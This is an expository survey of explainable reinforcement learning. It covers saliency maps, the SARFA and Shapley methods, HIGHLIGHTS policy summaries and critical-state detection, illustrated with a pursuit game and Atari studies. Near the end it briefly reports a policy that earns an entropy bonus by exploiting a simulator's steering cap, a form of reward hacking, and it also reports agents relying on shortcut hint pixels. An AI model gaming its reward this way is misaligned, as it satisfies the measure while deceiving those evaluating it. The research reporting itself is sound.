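# Explaining the behaviour of reinforcement-learning agents in simulated adversarial environments

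## Simulated agents, their opponents, and what it means to explain them

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error which actions bring it reward. Researchers have trained such agents to play video games and board games, to fight simulated air battles, and to attack or defend simulated computer networks. Most of these agents are now neural networks, which output an action for each situation without giving a reason for it. Researchers in explainable reinforcement learning try to explain why agents act as they do.

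The people who build an agent can be as puzzled by its behaviour as anyone else. In March 2016 DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo beat the professional Lee Sedol by four games to one. Its 37th move in the second game startled both Lee and the commentators. David Silver, a DeepMind researcher, reportedly had no insight into the move until he had gone through the program's calculations (Dazeley, Vamplew and Cruz, *Explainable Reinforcement Learning for Broad-XAI*, 2021).

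### A pursuit game

This section uses a small invented game to introduce the vocabulary. A chaser and a runner move simultaneously, one square at a time, on a seven-by-seven grid with a short wall in the middle. The chaser is the agent, and it wins by landing on the runner within twenty moves. Otherwise, the runner wins. The terms below are standard and appear in OpenAI's *Part 1*, the opening chapter of its introduction to reinforcement learning.

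The state is a complete description of the situation: both positions and the number of moves left. The observation is what the agent actually receives, and it can leave things out. When the wall stands between the players, the chaser has only the place where it last saw the runner. The available actions are up, down, left and right. The reward is a number that the environment returns after each move, in this game 0 until the end, then +1 for a catch or −1 for an escape. The agent's goal is the largest possible total of rewards, the return. (Many training methods also shrink later rewards by a discount factor, so that an early catch counts for more than a late one. The pursuit game does without.)

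The policy is the rule that maps an observation to a probability for each action. When the policy is a neural network, its last layer produces one raw score per action, the logit, and a function known as softmax converts the logits into probabilities. It raises the number e to the power of each logit and divides by the sum of the results:

p(a) = exp(x_a) / Σ_b exp(x_b)

where x_a is the logit of action a, and the sum runs over all the actions b. Suppose the runner is three squares to the right of the chaser and one square up, and the numbers are these:

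| Action | Logit | Probability | Q-value | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 2 | 0.64 | 0.6 | +0.19 |
| Up | 1 | 0.24 | 0.2 | −0.21 |
| Down | 0 | 0.09 | −0.1 | −0.51 |
| Left | −1 | 0.03 | −0.5 | −0.91 |

For "right", e² is about 7.39 and the four exponentials add up to about 11.48, so the probability is 7.39/11.48, or about 0.64. The probabilities depend only on the differences between logits. Adding 5 to all four would leave every probability unchanged, so a change in a logit does not necessarily change the agent's behaviour.

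The Q-value of an action is the return the agent can expect if it takes that action now and follows its policy afterwards. With rewards of +1 and −1, a Q-value of 0.6 means a catch in four games out of five. The state value, V(s), is the average of the Q-values weighted by the policy's probabilities, which comes to about 0.41 in this position. The advantage of an action is the difference between the two:

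A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

Moving right is therefore worth 0.19 more than the policy's average. The state value and the advantages provide different information. For example, a chaser one step from a cornered runner may have a state value near 1, but if every move leads to a catch, all its advantages are close to zero and its choice of move hardly matters.

Training methods differ in which of these numbers the network learns. *A Survey on Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Qing, Liu and colleagues, 2022) describes value-based methods as training a network to estimate Q-values and then taking the action with the highest one. Policy-based methods adjust the policy directly, typically by making actions with a positive advantage more likely. Because of this difference, an explanation of an agent's output has to specify which output it covers.

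Neither kind of network can be understood by reading its numbers. The sample network in OpenAI's chapter has two hidden layers of 64 units. With the pursuit game's five inputs (two coordinates for each player and the number of moves left) and four actions, it would have 4,804 adjustable numbers, and no single number has to represent "wall" or "runner".

### Opponents

In the standard mathematical model of reinforcement learning, one agent learns and everything else follows fixed rules. Littman (1994) pointed out in *Markov Games as a Framework for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* that this model can treat other players only as part of the environment, with behaviour that never changes. He proposed a broader framework in which several agents adapt at once, and worked out the case of exactly two agents with "diametrically opposed goals". An environment is adversarial in this sense when it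 contains an opponent whose gain is the agent's loss.

In such an environment, the numbers in the table are less informative than they seem because they depend on the opponent. The Q-value of 0.6 for "right" holds against the kind of runner the chaser met in training, but the same move could be poor against a runner with other habits. Opposed goals can also make it useful to be unpredictable. If the chaser always comes round the left end of the wall, a runner waiting behind it will escape to the right once it has noticed the pattern, so a good chaser varies which end it chooses. The optimal policy in Littman's demonstration game is also probabilistic. The probabilities may be the best available explanation of why such a chaser went left at a particular time.

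An agent in training needs opponents, and a convenient way to supply them is self-play, in which the agent trains against copies or earlier versions of itself. *Learning to Play* (Plaat, 2026) describes an early success, Gerald Tesauro's 1992 backgammon program TD-Gammon. It started with random weights and reached the level of an intermediate human player by playing against itself. With a simple look-ahead search added, it reached world class. AlphaGo's policy network first learned to imitate human moves from 30 million recorded positions, then played earlier versions of itself. According to *Reinforcement Learning in Strategy-Based and Atari Games* (2025), a review of DeepMind's work, the network produced by self-play won 80% of its games against the one trained only to imitate. Agents trained through self-play may be very strong and still have faced only opponents that play much as they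 do.

Hidden information also makes an agent's actions harder to explain. In poker, the other players' cards are hidden, as are most of an enemy's preparations in StarCraft. An agent's action may therefore depend on something it saw earlier that a snapshot of the current moment does not show.

Most of the research on explanation uses a handful of test beds:

- Atari games are old console games that agents usually learn from the pixels on the screen; the opponents, where there are any, belong to the game program and do not learn.
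- Chess and Go give both players full sight of the board, with roughly 10^47 and 10^170 possible positions by Plaat's figures.
- StarCraft II is a war game in real time, in which players gather resources, build armies and see only part of the map.
- In simulated air combat, an agent flies one aircraft against another and works from readings such as distance, speed and angle.
- In simulated computer networks, an attacking agent tries to take over machines while a defending agent tries to find it and shut it out.

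### Local and global explanations

Researchers in this field have not agreed on a definition of an explanation. Qing and colleagues found that some authors define explainability by how well people understand an agent's decision, and others by how well people can predict it. Under either definition, an explanation is an account of the agent, in terms a person can follow, that answers some question about why it acts as it does.

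Many of the techniques for explaining agents come from work on classifiers, which label images or texts one at a time. An agent's decisions, however, depend on one another. Dazeley and colleagues stress that an agent has reached its present state because of its own earlier actions, and that the reward for an action may arrive many steps later. For example, when the chaser steps away from the runner to close off the far end of the wall, the move helps it only several moves later.

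A local explanation concerns one decision, such as why the chaser moved right in the position above. A global explanation describes the whole policy, for instance that the chaser drives runners into corners and tends to lose them behind the wall. In *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, Saulières (2025) adds a level between the two, which explains one sequence of moves. Saulières covers more than 250 papers and reports that researchers have not agreed on one way to sort them. A local explanation can be right about one move but misleading about a later one, if the chaser attends to the runner early in the game and to the clock near the end.

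### Faithfulness and plausibility

Suppose the runner started on the right-hand side of the grid in every training game, and the chaser learned to open by moving right wherever the runner was. The explanation "It moves right because the runner is there" would fit every game anyone had watched, but it would be false. Starting the runner on the left would show this, because the chaser would still move right.

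Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, name the two qualities that differ in this example. Plausibility is how convincing an explanation is to people, and faithfulness is how accurately it reflects the process that produced the decision. They wrote about programs that handle language, but the distinction applies unchanged to agents, and research on agents provides a vivid example.

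In *Rationalization*, Ehsan, Harrison and colleagues (2017) set out to explain an agent's moves "as if a human had performed the behavior". They recorded 12 people thinking aloud while playing the arcade game Frogger, built a grammar from their 225 remarks, and trained a translation network to turn a state, an action and the following state into a sentence. On three maps, the network produced the kind of sentence the grammar specified in 69% to 80% of cases, against about 20% or less for a baseline that always used the most common kind. Then 53 adults watched three robots perform the same task identically. One gave the generated reasons, one only announced its moves, and one displayed numbers. Participants ranked the robot that gave reasons clearly above the other two, and one praised it for showing "what it's doing and why".

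But the translation network had no access to the agent's workings. It received only the situation before and after the move, so it would have produced the same explanation for any agent that made that move, however the agent chose it. Ehsan and colleagues acknowledged this and presented it as an acceptable trade-off for speed and ease of use. The experiment shows that people's satisfaction is no evidence of faithfulness, though it does not show that any particular explanation was false. Milani, Topin and colleagues (2022) warn in *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* that explanations of this type can earn unfounded trust.

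Asking people to judge an explanation's faithfulness directly would not help because, as Jacovi and Goldberg argue, people who understood the model well enough to judge would not need the explanation. Better performance on a task with explanations than without doesn't show that the explanations are faithful either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random meaningful words when its answer is right and random punctuation when its answer is wrong. Its users would soon learn when to rely on it and would do better at the task, even though every highlight misrepresented what the system had used to reach its answer.

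The remaining option is to test explanations against the model's behaviour, and each such test rests on an assumption. A common one is that two models that make the same decisions reason in the same way. But the chaser that always goes right and a chaser that tracks the runner could make the same opening moves throughout training, so agreement in familiar situations is weak evidence that they reason alike. Jacovi and Goldberg also think no explanation can be perfectly faithful, because every explanation simplifies, and they want researchers to measure degrees of faithfulness. This is not yet routine. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a thesis on language models, still treats testing faithfulness as an open problem, because the available tests rely on different assumptions and can give different results.

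### Explaining simulated pilots and soldiers

Explanation systems for simulated combatants predate the neural agents that now need explaining. *Agents that Learn to Explain Themselves* (Johnson, 1994) described Debrief, an addition to a simulated fighter pilot whose behaviour programmers had written as if-then rules. Debrief let a user question the simulated pilot after a mission, as real pilots are questioned in a debriefing.

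Debrief explained a decision by recalling the situation in which the simulated pilot had made it, then rerunning the decision, disconnected from the simulator, with one piece of the situation removed at a time. If the pilot now decided differently, the missing piece had mattered. Johnson chose this method over printing the rules that had led to the decision, because such printouts give the user too much programming detail and a typical mission involved more than 6,000 rule firings. For the decision to start using weapons, seven reruns were enough to identify the relevant facts about the other aircraft, including that it was known to be hostile and that the rules of engagement allowed an attack. Debrief could also name an action the pilot would have taken if the situation had been slightly different. It could handle 66 types of event, and US Naval Reserve fighter pilots who tried it found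 the explanations helpful for checking the agent's behaviour. It could not detect when a decision depended on something being absent, because there was then nothing to remove.

Ten years later, *An Explainable Artificial Intelligence System for Small-unit Tactical Behavior* (van Lent, Fisher and Mancuso, 2004) used the term "Explainable AI" and the abbreviation XAI, both now standard. The system was part of Full Spectrum Command, a training game in which a US Army captain commands about 120 simulated soldiers. During the review after a mission, the player could click on a soldier and choose from a menu of questions about the platoon's task, progress, organisation, losses and ammunition. The system answered by filling in prepared sentences from a log of the mission. Unlike Debrief, it ran no experiments. It could report that a platoon secures the perimeter of a building before the assault,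 but not why it does so first, because the reason had not been programmed in. Early versions also explained the behaviour of smaller units. The developers removed those explanations, partly because they revealed behaviour that departed from Army doctrine, which is some evidence that the explanations were faithful.

Both systems worked because people had already divided the agent's reasoning into named parts. Debrief could delete "known to be hostile" from the pilot's memory because a programmer had stored that belief separately, and the training game could report "clear building" because a designer had written a task of that name. A network trained on pixels has no such named beliefs or tasks. Researchers can still rerun its decisions with something removed, much as Johnson did, but they have to choose what to remove and then work out what the removal meant. Milani and colleagues trace the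 growth of interest in this problem after 2017 to an explainable-AI programme at DARPA, the US military's research agency.

Researchers have developed four approaches to explaining trained agents. Saliency maps mark the parts of the input that most affect the agent's output. Policy summaries use a few selected moments or a short description to show how the agent behaves overall. Counterfactual explanations show the smallest change to a situation that would have led the agent to act differently. Readable policies replace the network with a decision tree or a short program, and a related line of work examines the inside of the network.

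The approaches differ in how well their explanations match what drives the agent and how well they help people judge the agent and predict what it will do. They also differ in how well the explanations hold when the opponent changes its play or tries to exploit the agent, and in how well explanations found in a simulator apply to the setting it represents.

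## Saliency maps: which parts of the input change the action

The sentence generator that Ehsan and colleagues built could explain a Frogger agent's moves without access to the agent. A saliency map, by contrast, is computed from the agent's own network and shows how strongly the network's output responds when each part of the input changes. Johnson's Debrief worked on the same principle.

Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2018), in *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, argued that an explanation should come directly from the original policy and make sense to people without training in machine learning. Saliency maps appear to meet the first condition, because every value on a map is a measurement of the network that acts. Making a map requires no model of the game's rules, and some methods need only the agent's inputs and outputs. In a game with an opponent, a map can also show things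 that the game score does not, such as whether the agent responds to the opponent at all. However, a map shows only where a change in the input matters, and a person still has to work out why.

### Gradient maps

Early saliency maps of neural agents used derivatives. For an output f and a pixel x_i, the derivative ∂f/∂x_i measures how fast the output changes as the pixel gets slightly brighter. A network with several outputs has one such derivative for each output and pixel, and the full table is the Jacobian. Training already requires the network's derivatives, so a map takes little computation.

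Wang, Schaul and colleagues (2015), in *Dueling Network Architectures for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, made maps of this kind for an agent playing the driving game Enduro. Their network had two branches, one estimating the state value and the other the advantages. The state-value map marked the score display and the road, especially the horizon where new cars appear. The advantage map was faint when the road was clear, but marked a car directly ahead. This fits the meaning of the two quantities, since steering hardly matters on an empty road. The paper showed these maps for two moments of play.

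Gradient maps often look like scattered specks. *Why are Saliency Maps Noisy?* (2019) lists three possible reasons, all proposed for image classifiers:

- The specks may be accurate, because the network really does depend on scattered pixels.
- The derivatives may jump about, because these networks consist largely of straight-line pieces whose slope changes abruptly from one to the next.
- Important features may have derivatives near zero because the output has levelled off. Suppose the chaser in the pursuit game is next to the runner and 99.9% certain to step onto it. A tiny shift in the runner's position changes almost nothing, although deleting the runner would change everything.

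In *SmoothGrad*, Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017) found evidence for the second reason. They changed a photograph too slightly for a person to notice, and the derivatives for a single pixel swung widely while the classifier's answer stayed the same. To reduce this noise in the maps, they added random noise to about 50 copies of the image, made a map for each copy and averaged the maps. The averaged maps looked cleaner, and their marks were more often on the object. But they had no independent record of what the classifier used, so they judged the maps by eye. The averaged maps are therefore more plausible, but may or may not be more faithful.

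Greydanus and colleagues raised a different objection, which was that a derivative describes tiny changes to individual pixels, and these rarely correspond to anything that happens in a game. In Pong, for example, the ball moves or disappears rather than getting slightly brighter in one corner.

Researchers still use gradient maps. *Higher Resolution, Better Generalization* (2026) applies them to Starpilot, a shooting game with small, fast projectiles. The method takes the size of each derivative, scales these values from 0 to 1 and marks every pixel above 0.1. As the image grew from 64 to 112 pixels on a side, the share of pixels left unmarked rose from about 72% to 82% for one type of network, and the marked pixels became concentrated around the agent, nearby enemies and projectiles. The percentages depend on the 0.1 cut-off.

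### Blurring the screen patch by patch

Greydanus and colleagues replaced the tiny change with a visible one. Their agents each had a single network that produced both a policy and an estimate of the state value. The network received one grey 80-by-80 frame at a time and had a memory of earlier frames. The procedure for one frame is as follows:

1. Run the network on the frame and record its logits and its value estimate.
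2. Blur one small round patch. The new frame is I′ = I ⊙ (1 − M) + A ⊙ M, where I is the original frame, A is a blurred copy of it, and ⊙ multiplies pixel by pixel. M is a mask that is strongest at the centre of the patch and fades out around it.
3. Run the network on the blurred frame, with all earlier frames left as they were.
4. Score the patch for the policy by taking half the squared change in the logits, S_π = ½ Σ_a (x_a − x′_a)².
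5. Score it for the value estimate in the same way, S_V = ½ (V − V′)².
6. Repeat with a new patch every five pixels across and down, which makes 256 patches, then enlarge the grid of scores and lay it over the frame. The published maps show policy scores in blue and value scores in red.

A blur works better here than a grey square because the square adds edges and a colour that the network may respond to. Blurring the ball makes its exact position less certain but still shows roughly where it is.

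How the input is changed matters. *Benchmarking Perturbation-based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents* (Huber, Limmer and André, 2021) compares the blur with four alternatives. The simplest, occlusion, slides a patch of one colour across the screen. RISE covers the screen with many random masks and gives each pixel a high score if the agent's output tends to be high when that pixel is visible. LIME divides the frame into irregular regions, deletes them in different combinations and fits a simple model to the agent's responses. The fourth, SARFA, differs mainly in how it scores a change.

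### What the maps showed in Pong, Space Invaders and Breakout

Greydanus and colleagues trained agents on three games until they clearly exceeded human scores, then studied videos of the maps.

The Pong agent won over 95% of its games against the scripted opponent, often with a "kill shot" that the opponent could not return. The saliency maps cast doubt on the researchers' first impression from watching the play, which was that the agent lured its opponent to the bottom of the screen and then aimed for the top. While the agent was lining up the shot, almost nothing but its own paddle was salient, and even the ball was not. After the shot, only the ball was salient. Greydanus and colleagues concluded that the ball and the opponent moved so predictably that the agent could win by carrying out a precise series of moves, and that it had overfitted to this one opponent.

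That conclusion is reasonable, but the maps do not establish it. The blur affected only the current frame, so an agent that had already computed the ball's path from earlier frames could produce the same map. Playing the agent against a different opponent would have been a more direct test.

In Space Invaders, observers couldn't tell from the play whether the agent targeted individual aliens or fired into crowds. The policy map marked one alien before the agent fired at it, and the value map marked the same alien once the shot was on its way. Greydanus and colleagues interpreted this as aiming. Agents earlier in training showed no such pattern and seemed to fire upwards at random.

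Strong Breakout agents often dig a tunnel through one side of the brick wall, so that the ball bounces around behind it and scores quickly. The value map was fairly blank before tunnelling began, but 20 frames later it marked the far left of the wall, and it did so for another 70 frames. The researchers had expected the site of the tunnel to become salient early and remain so. They described the abrupt change as the agent entering a "tunneling mode", but later experiments with altered brick walls put that interpretation in doubt.

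The maps also helped to find faults. In Ms. Pac-Man, where the agents played poorly, several partly trained agents responded to the maze's corridors but not to the ghosts, so the researchers checked the reward and found that the agent lost nothing when a ghost caught it.

Memory was harder to study because it has no location on the screen. Greydanus and colleagues shrank the numbers in the network's memory by 1% and measured the change in the policy. In Pong and Breakout, the policy changed most just before the ball reached the paddle. The researchers warned that the agent might be sensitive to any disturbance at that moment.

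### The hint-pixel agents

Greydanus and colleagues tested whether saliency maps could expose agents that play well for the wrong reason by deliberately training such agents. They trained one set of agents to imitate a strong expert agent, and added a few "hint pixels" at the top of every frame to encode the move the expert would make. A control set received the same training with random values in the hint pixels, so those agents had to use the game itself.

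After three million frames, both sets of agents scored at or above human level, and the researchers could not tell them apart by watching them play. The saliency maps clearly differed in all three games. The first set's maps were brightest at the hint pixels, while the control set's maps marked the objects in play. Non-experts could often see the difference too.

This is the best evidence in the study, because the researchers knew the right answer in advance. Maier, Bayer and Krauss (2026) point out in *A Differentiable Atari VCS* that it is also the only case in which Greydanus and colleagues verified a map, and they had inserted the feature themselves. Hint pixels are easy to detect because they stay in one place, they contain the whole answer, and blurring one patch can destroy them. When an agent relies on an opponent's habits, there is no equivalent patch to blur. The agents also learned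 by imitating an expert, not from rewards.

### Scoring the action the agent chose

The blur method scores any change in the logits, even one that does not affect what the agent does. Suppose an agent has three actions with logits (2, 1, 0), and blurring one patch changes them to (3, 2, 1). The score is ½(1 + 1 + 1) = 1.5, but the action probabilities stay the same because every logit rose by the same amount. Blurring a second patch changes the original logits to (1, 2, 0). The agent now prefers the second action to the first, but the score is only ½(1 + 1 + 0) = 1.0. The first patch is therefore brighter on the map, although only the second changes the agent's preferred action. Greydanus and colleagues used logits because the maps looked sharper than those made from probabilities.

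*Explain Your Move* (Puri, Verma and colleagues, 2019) reports the same fault in chess. In one position, the program Stockfish moves a bishop to trap Black's rook and queen. White's queen plays no part in the trap, but removing it makes White's position worse, so the older methods mark it. They also mark a black pawn whose removal would only make a different bishop move more attractive.

Their method, SARFA (Specific and Relevant Feature Attribution), combines two quantities. The first is the drop in the probability of the chosen action â when a feature is removed, with probabilities calculated by applying softmax to the Q-values:

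Δp = P(s, â) − P(s′, â)

where s is the original state and s′ the altered one. The second quantity measures how far the other actions keep their standing relative to one another. It leaves out the chosen action, applies softmax to the rest before and after the change, and calculates the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how much two sets of probabilities differ. It is zero when they are identical. Puri and colleagues convert it into a similarity K and take the harmonic mean of the two quantities, which is low if either is low:

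K = 1 / (1 + KL)

S = 2KΔp / (K + Δp)

If the three numbers in the example are Q-values, the first patch leaves every probability unchanged, so Δp and the score are both zero. The second patch lowers the probability of the first action from 0.67 to 0.24, so Δp is 0.42. The relative probabilities of the other two actions change from 0.73 and 0.27 to 0.88 and 0.12. The KL divergence is 0.067, so K is 0.94 and the score is about 0.58.

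The table adds a third case, in which only a rival action becomes more attractive. It also includes object saliency, which Iyer and colleagues introduced in 2018. According to *Exploratory Not Explanatory* (2019), this method finds objects by comparing the image with stored templates, then masks them one at a time. Each object's score is the fall in the chosen action's Q-value when that object is masked.

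| Q-values (2, 1, 0) become | Half the squared change | Object saliency | SARFA |
|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 2, 1) | 1.5 | −1 | 0 |
| (1, 2, 0) | 1.0 | 1 | 0.58 |
| (2, 1, 1.5) | 1.1 | 0 | 0.26 |

Object saliency maps show things that people recognise, such as a ball or an enemy, but the method also responds to the first change, which does not affect the agent's choice. SARFA ranks the three changes sensibly. In the third case, its penalty for disturbing other actions has little effect on the score, which would be 0.27 without it. SARFA scores also depend on the scale of the rewards. Halving all the Q-values does not change the agent's preferences, but it lowers the second score from 0.58 to 0.33.

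Huber and colleagues define K in their appendix as the KL divergence itself. With that formula, the second patch would score about 0.12, and a feature that affected only the chosen action would score zero, the opposite of what Puri and colleagues intended.

Puri and colleagues tried SARFA on chess, Go and three Atari games. In a Go position where Black was trying to rescue three stones, the blur method's scoring marked almost every stone on the board, while SARFA marked the four white stones that threatened them and the black stones nearby. Three strong chess players also marked the important pieces in 100 puzzles, and SARFA matched their choices better than either older method. When a piece the players marked is compared with one they did not, SARFA gives the marked piece the higher score about 92% of the time. SARFA's maps therefore agree with human ideas about chess, though a program could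 find the right move in another way.

### Features that matter together

SARFA works by removing features from the input, so it cannot show that an empty square mattered. Debrief had the same limitation in 1994. Removal can also create states that cannot occur in the game, such as Pong without a paddle. Because SARFA tests each feature separately, it can miss features that serve the same purpose. If two pawns guard the same square, removing either one leaves the square guarded, so each may score zero even though removing both would change the move.

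Shapley values, which come from cooperative game theory, address the last problem. The method starts with all features unknown, reveals them one at a time and records how much each changes the output. It does this for every possible order and averages the results. In the example of the two pawns, whichever is revealed first receives all the credit, so averaging gives each pawn half.

Beechey, Smith and Şimşek (2025), in *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values*, adapted this to agents. When a feature is unknown, their method averages over states that the agent actually visits and that match the known features, which avoids impossible positions. They also separate three things that a map might explain:

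- the agent's behaviour, meaning the probability of an action
- its prediction, meaning its estimate of the return
- the outcome, meaning the return it would really get if it had to choose its action in this state without the unknown features.

In the pursuit game, the number of moves left could strongly affect the chaser's predicted return without affecting which way it steps. Beechey and colleagues argue that earlier uses of Shapley values often confused explaining the predicted return with explaining the action, and never explained outcomes.

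The drawback is the amount of computation, because the number of feature combinations doubles with each added feature. The pursuit game's five inputs have 32 combinations, but the pixels of an 80-by-80 screen have 2^6,400. In *Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning*, Beechey and Şimşek (2025) therefore train one network to estimate the agent's output when some features are hidden, and another to predict the Shapley values directly. They prove that the second network's results would be exact if it were flexible enough and perfectly trained. In practice, its errors become errors in the explanation. *ReShap* (2026) instead uses an image network to condense each frame into a short list of features, then computes Shapley values for those. A reader then has to work out what each feature represents.

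### Relevance propagation and built-in attention

Layer-wise relevance propagation works backwards through the network. It divides the output among the units in the layer below in proportion to how much each contributed, then repeats the division layer by layer until it reaches the pixels. If a unit has a relevance of 6 and received contributions of 2 and 1 from two units below, those units receive relevances of 4 and 2. The total relevance stays the same at every layer. In *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Beylier, Selder and colleagues (2025) prefer this method because its maps are usually sharper than gradient maps and it avoids the many runs that blurring requires. It needs access to the network's weights and activations.

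Other researchers build the map into the agent. An attention layer gives each region of the image a weight and passes on more information from regions with high weights, so the weights can serve as a map. But a high weight shows only that information was passed on, and later layers may not use it. The weights can also be hard to interpret. *Pay Attention to What and Where?* (2025) reports that an earlier attention agent, S3TA, produced seemingly random maps in games such as Atlantis, even though it had learned to play some of them. The paper's own design preserves the position of each part of the image throughout and yields sharper maps, judging by visual comparison.

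A stricter approach removes irrelevant parts of the image before the agent receives it. *Deep Reinforcement Learning via Object-Centric Attention* (2025) blanks out every pixel that does not belong to an object, so the agent cannot use the background, though it may still rely on the wrong objects. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (2025) tested agents with object-based inputs on modified Atari games. The inputs helped mainly when a game's appearance changed, but the agents still relied on shortcuts when its workings changed.

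### From single frames to whole games

Recent studies have extended saliency maps beyond single images. For agents that receive readings instead of images, as in simulated air combat, a map can be a list with a score for each reading. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning for assisting Air Traffic Controllers* (2026) plots such scores over a flight. The coordinates of a zone the aircraft must avoid matter most as it passes the zone, and its destination's coordinates matter most near the end of the flight.

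The saliency maps in *Mastering Atari 2600 Games with Discovered Options* (2026) show what an agent has learned about a game's structure rather than what influences a particular action. In Montezuma's Revenge, they highlight keys, doors, skulls and laser gates, all of which affect where the player can go next. *Saliency-Guided Representation with Consistency Policy Learning for Visual Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses gradient maps during training to steer the network towards the pixels that most affect its value estimate.

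Beylier and colleagues used saliency maps to measure how much relevance an agent gave to each object in a game. They labelled the objects in 50 frames, added up the relevance of each object's pixels and repeated this throughout training. Because the frames stayed the same, any change in the totals had to come from changes in the agent. They compared four training methods on four Atari games, with ten agents per method.

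In Breakout, by the end of training, about 60% of the relevance was on the bricks for agents trained by two value-based methods, DQN and QR-DQN, compared with about 20% for the policy-based methods, A2C and PPO. When the researchers changed the colour of the bricks, the DQN and QR-DQN agents lost nearly all of their score, while the A2C and PPO agents played as well as before. Changing the score display or the wall, which had little relevance for any of the agents, made no measurable difference. QR-DQN had scored about as well as A2C and PPO in the normal game, so its sensitivity to brick colour could not be detected from those scores alone.

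The researchers also built a version of Pong with a second ball that earned no reward. Agents trained on it still gave this ball some relevance, and in a separate test where they could reach only one of the two balls, they sometimes chose the unrewarded one. The main patterns in both games also appeared with gradient, SmoothGrad and blur maps, so they do not depend on one mapping method. These results are stronger than most interpretations of individual frames because the researchers checked the maps against behaviour. The method requires someone to decide in advance what counts as an object, and it can miss relationships between objects, such as the distance from the ball to the paddle.

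## Policy summaries: which moments show how an agent behaves

A saliency map covers one decision at a time, but an agent may make thousands in a single game. People often want to know about patterns across many decisions, such as whether the agent takes risks or what it does when cornered. Policy summaries are meant to show these patterns, usually in short video clips. In *Summarizing agent strategies*, Amir, Doshi-Velez and Sarne (2019) described this kind of overview as a key capability that intelligent agents lacked.

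*HIGHLIGHTS* (Amir and Amir, 2018) compares policy summaries to the highlight videos that sports scouts use to judge players. Watching an agent's full games takes a long time, and much of the footage is uninformative, like an hour of a self-driving car stuck in traffic. Because the clips are recordings of the agent, they show only actions it really took. Viewers need to understand the game but not neural networks.

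A summary can still mislead through its choice of moments, and viewers must work out for themselves why the agent acts as it does. In *Interestingness Elements for Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, Sequeira and Gervasio (2019) say that their clips are material for interpreting an agent's behaviour, not explanations of it. The main technical problem is therefore how to choose the moments.

### The HIGHLIGHTS algorithm

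Amir and Amir treat a state as important if the agent's choice of action there could make a large difference to its future rewards. They measure this by the gap between the highest and lowest Q-values:

I(s) = max_a Q(s, a) − min_a Q(s, a)

They tried the algorithm on agents playing Ms. Pac-Man, with these steps and settings:

1. Let the trained agent play, and calculate the importance of each state it reaches.
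2. Add the state to the summary if the summary has fewer than five clips. If it is full, add the state only if it is more important than the least important one there, which it then replaces.
3. Save a clip of 40 consecutive states that ends ten states after the important one, so that the viewer sees how the situation arose and what the agent did.
4. Ignore the next 50 states, so that clips do not overlap.
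5. Repeat for 50 games and show the five clips that remain.

The algorithm selects states while the agent plays, so it needs little memory. One drawback is that when a moderately important state enters the summary, step 4 excludes a more important state that comes 20 moves later. Over 50 games, however, a similar situation will often come up again.

The most important moments may all look alike. Suppose a three-clip summary contains two escapes from ghosts, with importance scores of 60 and 55, and one chance to eat a power pellet, with a score of 20. A new escape scores 57. The basic algorithm would drop the power pellet and show three escapes. The diverse version, HIGHLIGHTS-DIV, compares the new state only with the most similar state in the summary, so the new escape can replace only another escape. It needs a measure of how similar two states are, such as the distance between their lists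 of features.

### Large stakes and clear preferences

Other researchers have changed the importance formula. In *I Don't Think So*, Amitai and Amir (2022) use the gap between the best and second-best Q-values. They credit this rule to *Local and global explanations of agent behavior* (Huber, Weitz and colleagues, 2021). The new rule and the original can rank the same states in opposite orders.

Suppose Pac-Man comes to two junctions, each with three exits. At the ghost junction, two exits are safe and the third leads into a ghost, with Q-values of 10, 9.8 and −50. At the pellet junction, no ghosts are nearby but one exit leads to more food than the others, with Q-values of 5, 1 and 0. The gap between the best and worst Q-values is 60 at the ghost junction and 5 at the pellet junction. The gap between the best and second-best is 0.2 at the ghost junction and 4 at the pellet junction.

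The best-to-worst rule is good for finding moments when a mistake would be serious, and so for checking whether an agent avoids disasters. It is less useful for learning the agent's preferences, because the agent at the ghost junction has two almost equally good options. It also works poorly when there are many actions, as Amir and Amir acknowledge, because one terrible action that the agent would never choose can make an ordinary state look important.

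The second-best rule selects moments when the agent clearly prefers one action, so the clips show more about what the agent is trying to do. But it misses dangers that have more than one escape route, and it scores a moment zero whenever the two best actions have the same effect.

### Critical states

Huang, Bhatia and colleagues (2018), in *Establishing Appropriate Trust via Critical States*, wanted to help people decide whether to use a robot and when to take control from it. They defined critical states as those in which it matters greatly that the robot takes a certain action, and proposed two ways to find them. One uses the entropy of the policy, which measures how evenly the policy spreads its probabilities over the actions:

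H(s) = −Σ_a p(a) ln p(a)

Entropy is zero when the agent is certain to take one action, and highest when all actions are equally likely. A state is critical if its entropy is below a chosen threshold. Under the other rule, a state is critical if its highest Q-value exceeds its average Q-value by more than a threshold.

The table shows the results of all four rules at the two junctions. The entropy values are calculated assuming that the agent's action probabilities are the softmax of the Q-values.

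| Rule | Ghost junction | Pellet junction | More important |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best minus worst | 60 | 5 | Ghost |
| Best minus average | 20.1 | 3 | Ghost |
| Best minus second-best | 0.2 | 4 | Pellet |
| Entropy (lower is more critical) | 0.69 | 0.13 | Pellet |

The entropy rule needs only the agent's action probabilities, but its results depend on how the agent was trained. Ordinary training can produce a policy that is nearly certain of its action everywhere, which would make every state critical. Huang and colleagues therefore used maximum-entropy training, which adds a reward bonus for choosing actions more randomly. The agent then learns to commit to an action only where the choice matters.

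Even so, they found the Q-value rule more reliable, because a policy can earn the bonus by exploiting quirks of the simulator. For example, if the simulator caps steering commands, a policy can vary its commands randomly above the cap. The commands will look random, but the agent will always steer as hard as it can.

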